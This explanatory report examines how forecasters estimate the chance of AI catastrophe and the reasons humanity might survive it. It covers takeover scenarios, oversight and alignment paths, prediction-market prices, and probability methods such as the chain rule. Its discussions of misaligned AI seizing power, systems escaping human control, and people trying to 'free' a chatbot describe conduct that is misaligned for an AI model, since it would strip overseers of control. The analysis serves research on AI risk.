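# Estimating the ways humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe: luck, easy alignment and deliberate effort

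## What is being estimated

Estimates of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence usually come as one number, the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Researchers call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that p(doom) is subjective, because it reflects one person's judgement of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make safe and how well governments will cope, and there is no standard method for estimating it. Subtracting p(doom) from 100% gives the probability that humanity avoids such a catastrophe.

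People's estimates of the risk refer to quite different events. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a well-known list of estimates under the heading of human extinction, with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95% and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave his 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization, and he included wrongdoing by people and states. In this report, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future.

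### Two questions

How likely is humanity to avoid an AI catastrophe, and if it does, why? These two questions are easy to confuse, but a person can have a settled answer to one and have hardly thought about the other.

Take two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, who both put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80%.

| What happens (invented figures) | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, because ordinary commercial development yields safe systems | 60% | 8% |
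| No catastrophe, because AI never becomes capable enough to be dangerous | 12% | 12% |
| No catastrophe, because people worked to prevent one | 8% | 60% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 20% |

Anna and Ben both put p(doom) at 20%, but they disagree about why humanity would survive, which they might not notice if asked only for that number. Dividing each of the survival figures by 80% gives the probability of each reason if humanity survives. Anna gives a 75% chance that safety took little effort and a 10% chance that prevention made the difference. Ben reverses those two figures. Suppose that governments and companies drop all work on preventing catastrophe, and that nothing else would have rescued humanity in the cases where that work was the reason it survived. Anna's estimate of humanity's chance of survival then falls from 80% to 72%, and Ben's falls from 80% to 20%.

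Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have bet on why AI might turn out well. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, they assume that AI of general human ability arrives and that things go tolerably well, then bet on the reason. At one point the leading answer, at 17%, was that something close to present training methods "just works". Having AI systems do the safety research stood at 13%, and worldwide coordination to hold off powerful AI at 7%. These prices move a good deal. The idea that progress is naturally gradual enough to allow safe experimentation stood at 8% in that set of prices and at 18% in another from Manifold. No single reason reached 20% in either set.

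### Credence, alignment, takeover, oversight

A credence is a probability that expresses how confident a person is in a claim. It is not a frequency, since nobody can rerun the century many times and count the outcomes, and credences on this subject are rough and hard to check. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. It is written P(A | B) and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). Anna's 75% is the conditional probability that safety took little effort, given that there was no catastrophe. It equals her 60% for both being true divided by her 80% for no catastrophe.

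An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour fit what people intend, including when nobody can check or correct it. A system that behaves well only under observation is therefore not aligned. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use the word more loosely, to mean that the goals of very powerful AI systems keep those systems from destroying humanity. By this definition, an AI that doesn't care about people could qualify if its goals don't conflict with theirs.

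Oversight means detecting and disabling AI systems that would cause catastrophe, whatever their goals. If powerful systems exist and some are misaligned, oversight is the remaining way to avoid catastrophe.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. This is one form of catastrophe, and it need not kill everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the term more broadly. It counts a takeover by AI that is well aligned and open to correction as a benign outcome, and the only one that brings explosive abundance. Most other writers would not call that a takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, for example, restricts the term to misaligned systems that seize effectively all power. It excludes power that AI systems gain by payment or trade with humans, if they largely keep to the deals.

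### Christiano's figures of 2023

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published separate estimates for these events, which do get confused. That year he told a podcast that he saw perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline of Al-Sibai's article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, turned this into a flat 20% chance of an apocalypse.

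Christiano gave three main figures. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by the successors that those systems build in turn. He put the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, where "powerful" meant able to make human labour obsolete. And he gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within the same ten years. The three figures overlap, so adding them would count some futures twice. His post supplied enough detail to cut them into pieces that do not overlap:

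| Outcome | Christiano's credence, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people live | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die (in a more destructive war, for instance) | 9% |
| The future spoiled in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Takeover is 11 + 11, or 22%. Most people dying is 11 + 9, or 20%. The spoiled future is every row but the last, or 46%. The categories fit together slightly inexactly because Christiano counted deaths only within ten years but set no such limit for takeover, though he thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within that period. He also treated the death of most humans without a takeover as if it were about as likely as extinction, which he later called imprecise.

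So Christiano's probability that things would go well was 80%, 78% or 54%, depending on whether that meant avoiding mass death, takeover or an "irreversibly messed up" future. Even the 54% is not the probability of a good future. One objection in the discussion of *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* was that a future could be neither good nor irreversibly messed up. An immortal dictator kept in place by AI would be bad, but whether it was irreversibly bad would depend on one person's psychology.

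All these figures assumed that people would do their best to prevent disaster. When a reader pressed him on what would happen without any such effort, Christiano put the probability of takeover by human-built AI at about 50%, compared with 15% if people did try, though he added that "no effort" was not a fully coherent thing to imagine. The two numbers give a rough estimate of how much of his optimism depended on effort. Of the 85% probability he gave to avoiding such a takeover, about 50 percentage points, or three fifths, would remain without any effort, and effort added the other 35. This split assumes that effort never causes a takeover that would not otherwise have happened.

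### Three thresholds for success

The lowest bar is that humanity does not go extinct. People disagree about how much lower this is than the bar of avoiding takeover. Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%, where extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years as a result. The argument rests largely on how little an AI would lose by keeping people alive. An AI that covered the Earth in industry would kill everyone as a by-product unless it had some motive not to, but sparing them would probably delay it by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very faint concern for humans might therefore be enough. One reader replied that he would put the chance of AI systems having even that much concern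 at no more than 10% to 15%.

If a person thinks takeover is 20% likely (an invented figure) and accepts the 25% chance that a takeover causes extinction, their probability of extinction by this route is 5%. They could sincerely report a 95% chance of survival, or 80% if they count only outcomes without a takeover. Redwood Research does not think this difference should change anyone's actions much, since people who survive a takeover have still lost control of their future.

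A higher bar is that humanity keeps its autonomy. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny; and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people considerable personal freedom. They count the first three as failures to survive, but not loss of control alone. They would therefore count a mild and permanent government by machines as survival, while Christiano would have counted it as takeover. They point out that the stricter the definition of doom, the lower its probability, so readers comparing their results with his need to allow for the difference in definitions.

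The highest bar is for humanity to secure most of the value that the future could have had. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes Surviving from Flourishing. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future given that we survive. MacAskill's view is roughly that survival is more than 80% likely, but that the future we should then expect is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we use 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the quality of surviving futures to the maximum would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He is much less sure that anyone knows how to raise that quality.

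The 10% is an average, not a probability, but it still limits how likely humanity is to meet the highest bar. If no future is worse than nothing (a simplification, since some futures might contain more suffering than good), at most a fifth of the surviving futures can reach half of the attainable value, because any larger share would by itself lift the average above 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, the overall chance of reaching that bar is therefore at most 16%. Somebody with these views could be fairly confident of survival and still think it unlikely that humanity will get even half of the attainable value. The Manifold traders' "okay" sets a lower bar, at 20% of the maximum, but also requires that people now alive do not die or suffer some other awful fate.

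### Over what period

A probability of survival also needs an end date. Christiano mostly looks ten years past the arrival of powerful AI, MacAskill looks at this century, and Cappelen and colleagues look at a few thousand years.

Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on which outcomes they cover and over what period. In spring 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with outstanding records, spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, at the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%.

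Two things changed between those questions, the period and the definition. The original definition covered only extinction, or a collapse to under a million people or a tiny world economy, lasting a million years. A prosperous world under AI rule would not have met it. But loosening the definition did not close the gap by itself. When the organisers kept the deadline of 2100 and asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics. The longer period probably accounts for much of the narrowing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, which also suggests that many of the sceptics expected trouble later rather than never.

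How much a longer period adds to the total risk depends on how the risk is spread over time. With a constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year (again an invented figure), the total is 1% over ten years, about 7% over 75 years and about 95% over 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues argue similarly that small risks build up unless they are perfectly correlated. But if nearly all the danger comes in a single period soon after powerful AI arrives, as Christiano believed of takeover, most of it will fall within the first decade, and the totals for ten years and a thousand years will be close.

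The period also affects which reasons are plausible. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades and so explain why humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, but it is much less likely to explain why humanity still exists in the year 5000.

### Why the reasons matter in practice

Which work is most useful depends on why humanity is likely to survive. Cappelen and colleagues consider four possible reasons: the science of powerful AI proves too hard, humanity bans it, its goals turn out to be compatible with ours, or people reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. If the science is too hard, nobody needs to prevent extinction by AI, and safety researchers would do better to work on misinformation or people's growing dependence on machines. If compatible goals are the likely reason, technical alignment research is worth funding. Cappelen and colleagues argue that treating AI systems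 as partners with rights would also be worthwhile in that case, because trying to dominate them could start a conflict. Survival by detection requires investment in monitoring tools and great care to prevent accidents.

Relying on a ban can conflict with the other ways of avoiding catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that is capable of destroying a small city. A safety technology stops it and nobody is hurt, so AI development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If accidents would bring about a ban, then work that prevents them has the drawback of making a ban less likely. They admit that the size of this drawback is hard to estimate and that it doesn't follow that any particular accident should be allowed to happen. They conclude that people who place their hopes in a ban should prepare to turn accidents into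 political action, and may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards over licences that keep risky systems off the market. Someone who expects oversight to save humanity would want the licences.

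## Dividing survival into separate paths

A survival path is a distinct reason catastrophe might not happen. Anna's estimate was easy to compare with Ben's because their rows, which included catastrophe, did not overlap and covered every possible outcome. If paths overlap, adding them up counts some futures twice and makes survival look too likely. Leaving out a path makes survival look too unlikely.

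A division is also more useful if different evidence bears on different paths. "AI arrives before 2050 and turns out safe" and "AI arrives after 2050 and turns out safe" do not overlap, but estimating them separately adds little because most discoveries about AI safety would raise or lower the probability of both. It makes more sense to separate whether researchers will run out of ways to improve AI from whether governments can agree to ban it, because a laboratory result could settle much of the first question and barely affect the second.

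People usually avoid gaps and overlaps in a classification by asking a series of questions whose answers exclude one another. *TASRA* (2023) classifies the harms that AI could do to society this way. One of its six types covers harms for which no single institution is primarily responsible. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. Survival is harder to sort this way because several things might each be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

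### Four paths from two premises

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument for doom with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" here means capable of threatening humanity's survival, whatever level of intelligence that takes. If humanity survives, at least one of the premises is false.

Each of their four reasons for survival would make one of the premises false. The premise about power would be false if the science proved too hard (a "technical plateau") or if humanity banned the research (a "cultural plateau"). The premise about destruction would be false if alignment or oversight allowed extremely powerful systems to exist without destroying humanity.

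Logically, no case can fall between the two premises, but some cases don't fit neatly into the smaller divisions. A war that wrecked the world's chip factories could hold AI back permanently without any scientific barrier or ban. Cappelen and colleagues mention a milder case, in which funding dries up and researchers' own norms turn against the work, and they leave readers to decide whether this is a technical or a cultural plateau. The choice doesn't change the total chance of survival, but it does change the estimate of how much of that chance depends on human decisions.

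The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a more serious problem with the technical plateau. Some risks build up gradually, as when banks' reserves dwindled before the financial crisis until a shock brought the system down. Ordinary AI systems, spread through government, finance and the military, could weaken society in the same way, and the danger would continue after AI progress stopped. In their December 2025 replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that if AI causes extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to do so, and so no technical plateau had occurred. This keeps the categories consistent but makes a plateau much harder to recognise, because someone who saw progress stop in 2035 would still need to know what the existing systems would do over the following centuries.

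Different evidence bears on each of the four paths, with some overlap. Faster progress in AI makes a technical plateau less likely but has little bearing on whether a treaty is possible. A finding that AI systems compete with people for power would count against both alignment and oversight, since a system in conflict with people is also harder to control. A serious accident could make alignment look less likely and a ban more likely.

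Several possible futures don't fit neatly into any of the four paths. Powerful AI systems might try to destroy humanity and fail every time. Cappelen and colleagues call this incredible good luck, and point out that people would need it repeatedly over thousands of years. Humans might also upload their minds and merge with AI, which could count as alignment if the AI systems spared humanity as one of their own. It is debatable whether this would be survival, since we usually think that early hominids died out, not that they became us.

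People might also survive because rival AI systems are deadlocked with one another. Cappelen and colleagues at first treated this as an extreme case of oversight. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humans carry out oversight, whereas in some futures with many powerful systems, aligned AI restrains misaligned AI. Cappelen and colleagues have since agreed to count survival among many competing systems as a fifth path.

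Cappelen and colleagues also give a simple model of why many systems might be safer than one. Suppose that a superintelligent AI has a 60% chance of being aligned (an invented figure). If one system takes over, humanity has a 60% chance of survival. If many systems bargain with each other, about 60% of them will be aligned, and humanity survives with about 60% of the available resources. Most people would prefer that to a 60% chance of everything. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might easily kill everyone despite the others, or alignment might make a system less capable and so weaken its bargaining position. Cappelen and colleagues do not decide whether one system or many would be safer. Settling that question would require evidence about how AI systems treat each other, which is a good reason to estimate this path separately from human oversight.

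### When more than one path would have been enough

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish two ways of assigning credit for survival. In their example, you are stranded on a desert island, and two companies might each send a boat. Both boats arrive, but you can board only one, and you take company 1's. In the narrow sense, you survived because of company 1. In the broad sense, you also survived because of company 2, since its boat would have been enough.

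Suppose company 1 has a 60% chance of sending a boat and company 2 independently has a 50% chance.

| What happens (invented figures) | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only company 1 sends a boat | 30% |
| Only company 2 sends a boat | 20% |
| Both send a boat | 30% |
| Neither does | 20% |

Your chance of survival is 80%. If you always board company 1's boat when both arrive, narrow credit is 60% for company 1 and 20% for company 2, which adds up to 80%. Broad credit is 60% and 50%, which adds up to 110% because it counts the cases with two boats twice.

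To estimate the total, Cappelen and colleagues recommend asking how likely company 2 is to send a boat if company 1 doesn't. The answer is 50%, the same as company 2's overall chance, but only because the two companies are independent. If one storm could keep both boats in harbour, the answer would be lower. They treat their four paths the same way, estimating the chance of each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Futures that contain both a scientific barrier and a ban are therefore counted only once.

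It does affect the explanation of why humanity survived. Narrow credit depends on an arbitrary rule for ties. If you preferred company 2's boat, company 1's credit would fall from 60% to 30%, even though neither company had changed its plans. Narrow credit also doesn't measure how much a company matters. If company 1 went bankrupt, your chance of survival would fall from 80% to 50%, a loss of only 30 points, although the company's narrow credit is 60%.

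The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose humanity bans research that would never have succeeded. People will credit either the technical barrier or the ban, depending on which they check for first, but they would still agree that lifting the ban would have been harmless. So when two paths would each have been enough, saying what would have happened without each of them is more informative than naming a single cause.

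### Yudkowsky's market on okay outcomes

*If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* lists many more reasons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks. Yudkowsky wrote the list, although he thinks catastrophe is very likely. He describes it as stories he can rationalise about how things might turn out okay.

Yudkowsky counts an outcome as "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value humanity could have attained by successfully giving superintelligent AI the values people would hold after full reflection. One answer, in which civilisation crashes and a wiser one replaces it, can count as okay even if many people now alive die. If AI kept everyone comfortable on Earth but wasted the rest of the reachable universe, Cappelen and colleagues could count that as survival, but it would probably fall well short of 20%. One trader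 thought capturing 20% of the value would be harder than alignment.

The table gives the main answers and their prices on two dates.

| Reason for an okay outcome, in brief | 15 December 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something like present training methods "just works" | 18% | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough to allow safe experimentation | 5% | 18% |
| Something wonderful that is not on the list | 8% | 16% |
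| Ordinary alignment work proves easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 7% | 9% |
| AI systems do the alignment research | 6% | 9% |
| Humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort on alignment | 6% | 6% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes the present kind | 5% | 6% |
| Early AI makes civilisation saner and better coordinated | 5% | 5% |
| Worldwide coordination holds off powerful AI | 1.3% | 3% |
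| Rival AI systems balance one another, with humanity included | 1% | 1.5% |
| An AI that nobody could align happens to want a good universe | 33% | 1.3% |

About half of the February total is on answers that Cappelen and colleagues would group under alignment, so their scheme makes few distinctions in the area that traders consider most promising. None of these answers mentions people catching and disabling dangerous systems, and a technical plateau cannot appear because the question assumes AGI.

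The prices are weak evidence. In December the leading answer was that an AI with strange motives would happen to want a universe full of cheerful conscious life. Over the next ten weeks its price fell from 33% to 1.3%, and it's hard to think of anything people could have learned in that time to justify the change. In the comments on *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, one trader complains that prices have become "insanely erratic" and another says that they are very easy to move. Since the answers share a total of 100%, a large bet on one also distorts the rest. If we leave out the strange-motives answer, the share of "Just works" in what remains fell from 27% to 19% between the two dates, even though its price rose by a point.

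The answers also overlap. Gradual progress might give researchers time to use AI for alignment research, which might then prove easier than Yudkowsky expected. Three answers would be true at once, and traders would have to guess which one would be counted as correct. Yudkowsky concedes in his wording that the answer about a saner civilisation does not exclude all the others. He clarified that an okay outcome achieved through careful alignment work could not count towards the answer about strange motives, but most of the overlaps remain.

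Traders bet play money, so they lose little when they are wrong. One bet on the new kind of AI because he hoped to build something like it, and said he mainly wanted to inform people who influence research. Another trader advised him to bet on questions that would resolve sooner. The market could take decades to resolve, and it might never do so. In July 2025, a separate market on Manifold gave a 29% chance that Yudkowsky's market would end with no valid answer.

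One trader observed that traders can't collect their winnings if they are dead. This is a bigger problem for bets on whether AI will kill everyone than for bets on why things went well. Every answer on Yudkowsky's list pays nothing in a bad outcome, so the risk of one gives traders no reason to prefer any answer over another, though it does reduce the reward for thinking hard about them.

A bet on the end of the world can work if the pessimist is paid first. Caplan, an economist who finds Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, gave him $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest and the risk of default, Yudkowsky breaks even on average if the chance of the world ending by then is 50%. But the bet depends only on whether the world survives, so its outcome would not show why it did.

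Yudkowsky also used the market to warn against long lists. In an earlier set of prices from *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, 3% was on the sarcastic answer that if you divide okay outcomes into enough categories, reality will be impressed and give them more probability. His point is that listing 15 ways for things to go well doesn't make a good outcome any likelier, especially if nobody breaks down the bad outcomes in as much detail. Splitting a category also affects how people judge its probability. A trader replied that arguments for doom don't make doom any likelier either. The warning does not apply to the total here, because traders assume an okay outcome and only divide it up. But since a joke answer held 3%, differences of two or three points between the serious answers probably mean very little.

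The list is more useful than the prices. It is a good check on whether a shorter division has left something out.

### Survival as a series of stages

In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks where the world could safely end up and lists five possible end results. Two are catastrophes, one caused by humans who control AGI and the other by AGI itself. In the other three, the world permanently lacks AGI, humans control AGI indefinitely, or aligned AGI takes control without catastrophe.

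Mowshowitz then describes stages the world might pass through. At first, no existing model could become an AGI without further training. Later, some models could become one if somebody built the right software around them, and later still, people know how to build it. AGI then exists under human control, some of it escapes control, and eventually AGI controls the future. At most of these stages, it also matters whether there is one such system, a few, or so many that almost anyone can use them. He expects the world to drift towards later stages and more systems, and thinks going back is often much harder.

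A stage counts as a way to survive only if it is not catastrophic and the world can stay there. Suppose many people have AGI and all of it is under control. This is not a catastrophe, but somebody will want to set their system free. Mowshowitz notes that people have already tried to "free" Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. To stay at this stage, people would have to make freeing an AGI impossible or hunt down every system that escaped. Stability is easier to imagine with one AGI, or with a few groups that coordinate, if those in charge have solved alignment well enough to keep control. Even then, something must prevent others from building their own AGI.

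Alignment and oversight have to last, which the four paths can hide. An aligned system in 2035 doesn't save anyone if a rival builds a misaligned one in 2036. Cappelen and colleagues account for this by requiring survival for thousands of years. Mowshowitz's stages show where survival could fail along the way, and they are easier to check against events.

His stages are less suitable for adding up probabilities because one future can pass through six of them. Only the end results exclude one another, and even these do not match the four paths one to one. A world that permanently lacks AGI could result from either plateau, and alignment could lead to control by humans or by AGI. A reader also pointed out that AGI might exist and not be very powerful. If half a data centre's computing produced only the equivalent of one Einstein, the world would look much like the present one and would not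 clearly belong in any of the five categories. The four paths handle this case better, since they would count it as a technical plateau if such systems could not threaten humanity, however intelligent they were.

### Unlisted paths

Each of these lists might omit the reason humanity actually survives. Dung argues that the four paths are not obviously complete, so the risk that remains after counting them is only an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues had already suggested that one could add a path for "other survival stories", and in their replies they accept his point in principle but doubt that the omission matters much. When you estimate how likely a friend is to come to your party, you might consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. Your friend could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising.

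The comparison with party guests makes the residual look too small. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Critics have already persuaded Cappelen and colleagues to add a fifth path to their original four. Their original paper had described a version of that path, though, so they had miscategorised it more than overlooked it.

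The natural way to include a residual is to estimate the chance that an unlisted path saves humanity if all the listed ones fail. If the listed paths leave a 40% chance of catastrophe, a residual with a 10% chance of working lowers the risk to 36%, and one with a 50% chance lowers it to 20%.

The 16% that traders put on "something wonderful" is a share of okay outcomes, so it shouldn't be used here as the chance of rescue when everything else has failed. If someone's listed paths add up to an 80% chance of survival and unlisted paths make up 16% of all survival, the total chance of survival is 80% divided by 0.84, or about 95%. Unlisted paths would then have to rescue humanity in about three quarters of the cases where all the listed ones had failed. If the listed paths add up to only 10%, the same 16% share requires a chance of rescue of about 2%.

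There is no established figure for the residual, but a 5% to 20% chance of rescue seems a reasonable range to try, though this is a judgement. Once somebody can describe how an unlisted path would work, that path should get its own estimate, as survival among rival AI systems now does. If the residual is larger than the estimates for most of the listed paths, the forecaster either is relying mainly on hope or needs a better list.

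The method may also miss some disasters. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a race to build AI might lead the United States and China into nuclear war without either country building an extremely powerful system. Their method would count this as a plateau, and therefore as survival, even though the AI race had contributed to the disaster. The risk that remains after the four paths is therefore an upper bound only on the risk of destruction by extremely powerful AI. The total risk of catastrophe from AI, including indirect harms like this war, could be higher.

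## Turning paths into probabilities

Humanity survives if any one path succeeds, so the probability of catastrophe is the probability that they all fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins in turn. If a coin lands heads, humanity survives and the tossing stops. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the next one, and catastrophe happens if all four land tails.

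### The chain rule

Let T, C, A and O stand for the failure of a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T, C and A)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the events are related. The hard part is estimating each factor under its conditions. To estimate the third, one has to imagine a world where there was no scientific barrier and no ban held, perhaps because rival countries were racing each other, and then judge how likely alignment is to fail in that world rather than in general.

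Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for five invented characters. Each figure in the table below is the chance that a path succeeds if the paths above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
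| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The same figures also give a probability for each reason humanity might survive. The alignment fan gives a technical plateau a 10% chance and a ban a 20% chance in the other 90% of futures, or 18% overall. Alignment prevents catastrophe in half of the remaining 72%, or 36%, and oversight does so in 40% of the last 36%, or 14.4%. Dividing each result by the total chance of survival, 78.4%, gives that reason's share of survival.

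| What happens (alignment fan) | Probability | Share of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 13% |
| Cultural plateau | 18% | 23% |
| Alignment | 36% | 46% |
| Oversight | 14.4% | 18% |
| Catastrophe | 21.6% | – |

The alignment fan thinks oversight is twice as likely to work as a ban (40% against 20%), yet a ban gets a larger share of survival because oversight gets credit only in futures where the other three paths have failed. If the four paths were independent and we checked them in the opposite order, oversight would get 40%, alignment 30%, a ban 6% and a technical plateau 2.4%, and the total would still be 78.4%. The shares depend on the order of checking because they measure narrow credit, as with the two boats.

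Cappelen and colleagues' main point is that moderate disagreements about each path can produce an enormous disagreement about catastrophe. Their pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 65.61% and their strong optimist at 0.01%, a ratio of 6,561. They mistakenly write that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times likelier. The two probabilities of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, so the optimist thinks survival about 2.9 times as likely as the pessimist does. They also make a smaller error about a hesitant pessimist, who gives each path between a 5% and a 25% chance. They put the resulting risk of catastrophe at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, the probability of four failures at 75% each. Neither error affects the main point.

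They also argue that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable view. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that some plateau will prevent catastrophe. To keep the risk below 5%, you must expect alignment or oversight to prevent catastrophe in more than three quarters of the remaining 20% of futures, where extremely powerful AI exists. That is a lot of confidence to have in two paths with serious known problems, but it is attainable. A 50% chance that alignment works, and a 50% chance that oversight works if alignment fails, comes to exactly three quarters. Someone who is 95% sure of a plateau doesn't need alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%. The argument mainly shows sceptics how much confidence they need, and in which paths.

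### Failures with a common cause

We can estimate each path's probability of failure separately and multiply the results only if the failure of one path doesn't change the probability that the others will fail.

Suppose two safeguards address the same problem, which we think is equally likely to be easy or hard (all these figures are invented). Each safeguard fails 10% of the time if the problem is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard, and at either level of difficulty the failures are independent. Both safeguards therefore fail 1% of the time if the problem is easy and 81% of the time if it is hard, which averages to 41%. Each safeguard fails 50% of the time overall, so treating the failures as independent overall would give 25%, which is too low.

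The chain rule gives the same answer if we use the right conditional probability. Once the first safeguard has failed, there is a 90% chance that we are in the hard world. The second then fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Since the first has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%. The mistake was to keep using 50% for the second safeguard after learning that the first had failed.

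The error is much larger with four safeguards. The easy world then matches the strong optimist's column, and the hard world matches the pessimist's. Someone who can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist might give every path 50%, as the moderate optimist does, and get a 6.25% risk of catastrophe. But if one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the risk is the average of 0.01% and 65.61%, or about 33%.

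Cappelen and colleagues say that our prospects depend on whether the holes in each layer of safety are independent of the others. Their method requires conditional probabilities, but people may mistakenly fill in the table with unconditional ones. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, Marco Grossi (2025) argues that the relations between the layers matter even for someone with no reason to favour any particular probability, and that such a person should think catastrophe more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

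Dependence can also reduce the risk. Suppose alignment fails half the time, and a ban fails 30% of the time when alignment is visibly failing but 70% of the time otherwise. The ban still fails half the time overall, but both fail together in 15% of cases, instead of the 25% expected if the failures were independent. Frightening accidents might create this kind of dependence. Dependence seems less likely to help with alignment and oversight, since conflict between people and AI systems would undermine both.

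One way to avoid the error is to estimate the whole chain separately for an easy world and a hard one, then average the two results, weighted by how likely each world is. Most people will find this easier than guessing how much the failure of three paths should lower their confidence in the fourth.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Many estimates start with catastrophe and list what has to happen for it to occur. The best known is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His argument has six premises, which concern the period up to 2070. In brief:

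1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
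5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. As Alex Bates recounts in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the result was about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10% without publishing what had changed in the individual steps. A small increase in each step would have been enough, since six steps of 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six of 68% each to about 10%.

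When the argument takes this form, anyone who doubts one premise has a reason to doubt the conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues started from survival partly for this reason. People are apt to call a story about destruction speculative, but a sceptic given a list of survival paths has to say which one will work, and that answer may be just as speculative. Their method still estimates the chance of catastrophe by multiplying probabilities, but it uses those of four failures instead of Carlsmith's six premises.

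### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that long chains like this make their conclusions look too unlikely. His standard example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Trump's route into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, prediction markets put his chances at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that this implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market price to cite, a forecaster who gave those figures would have sounded overconfident.

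*The multiple stage fallacy* makes the charge in three parts. First, people don't update enough on the earlier stages. If Trump had really won the first four, we would have learned that our picture of the electorate was wrong, which is easy to miss when we only imagine him winning them. Second, people forget that some of the listed steps may be unnecessary because there is more than one way to reach a stage, though this doesn't seem to have been Silver's problem. Third, people prefer probabilities near the middle, and multiplying enough of these together can bring the estimate for anything close to zero, so a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

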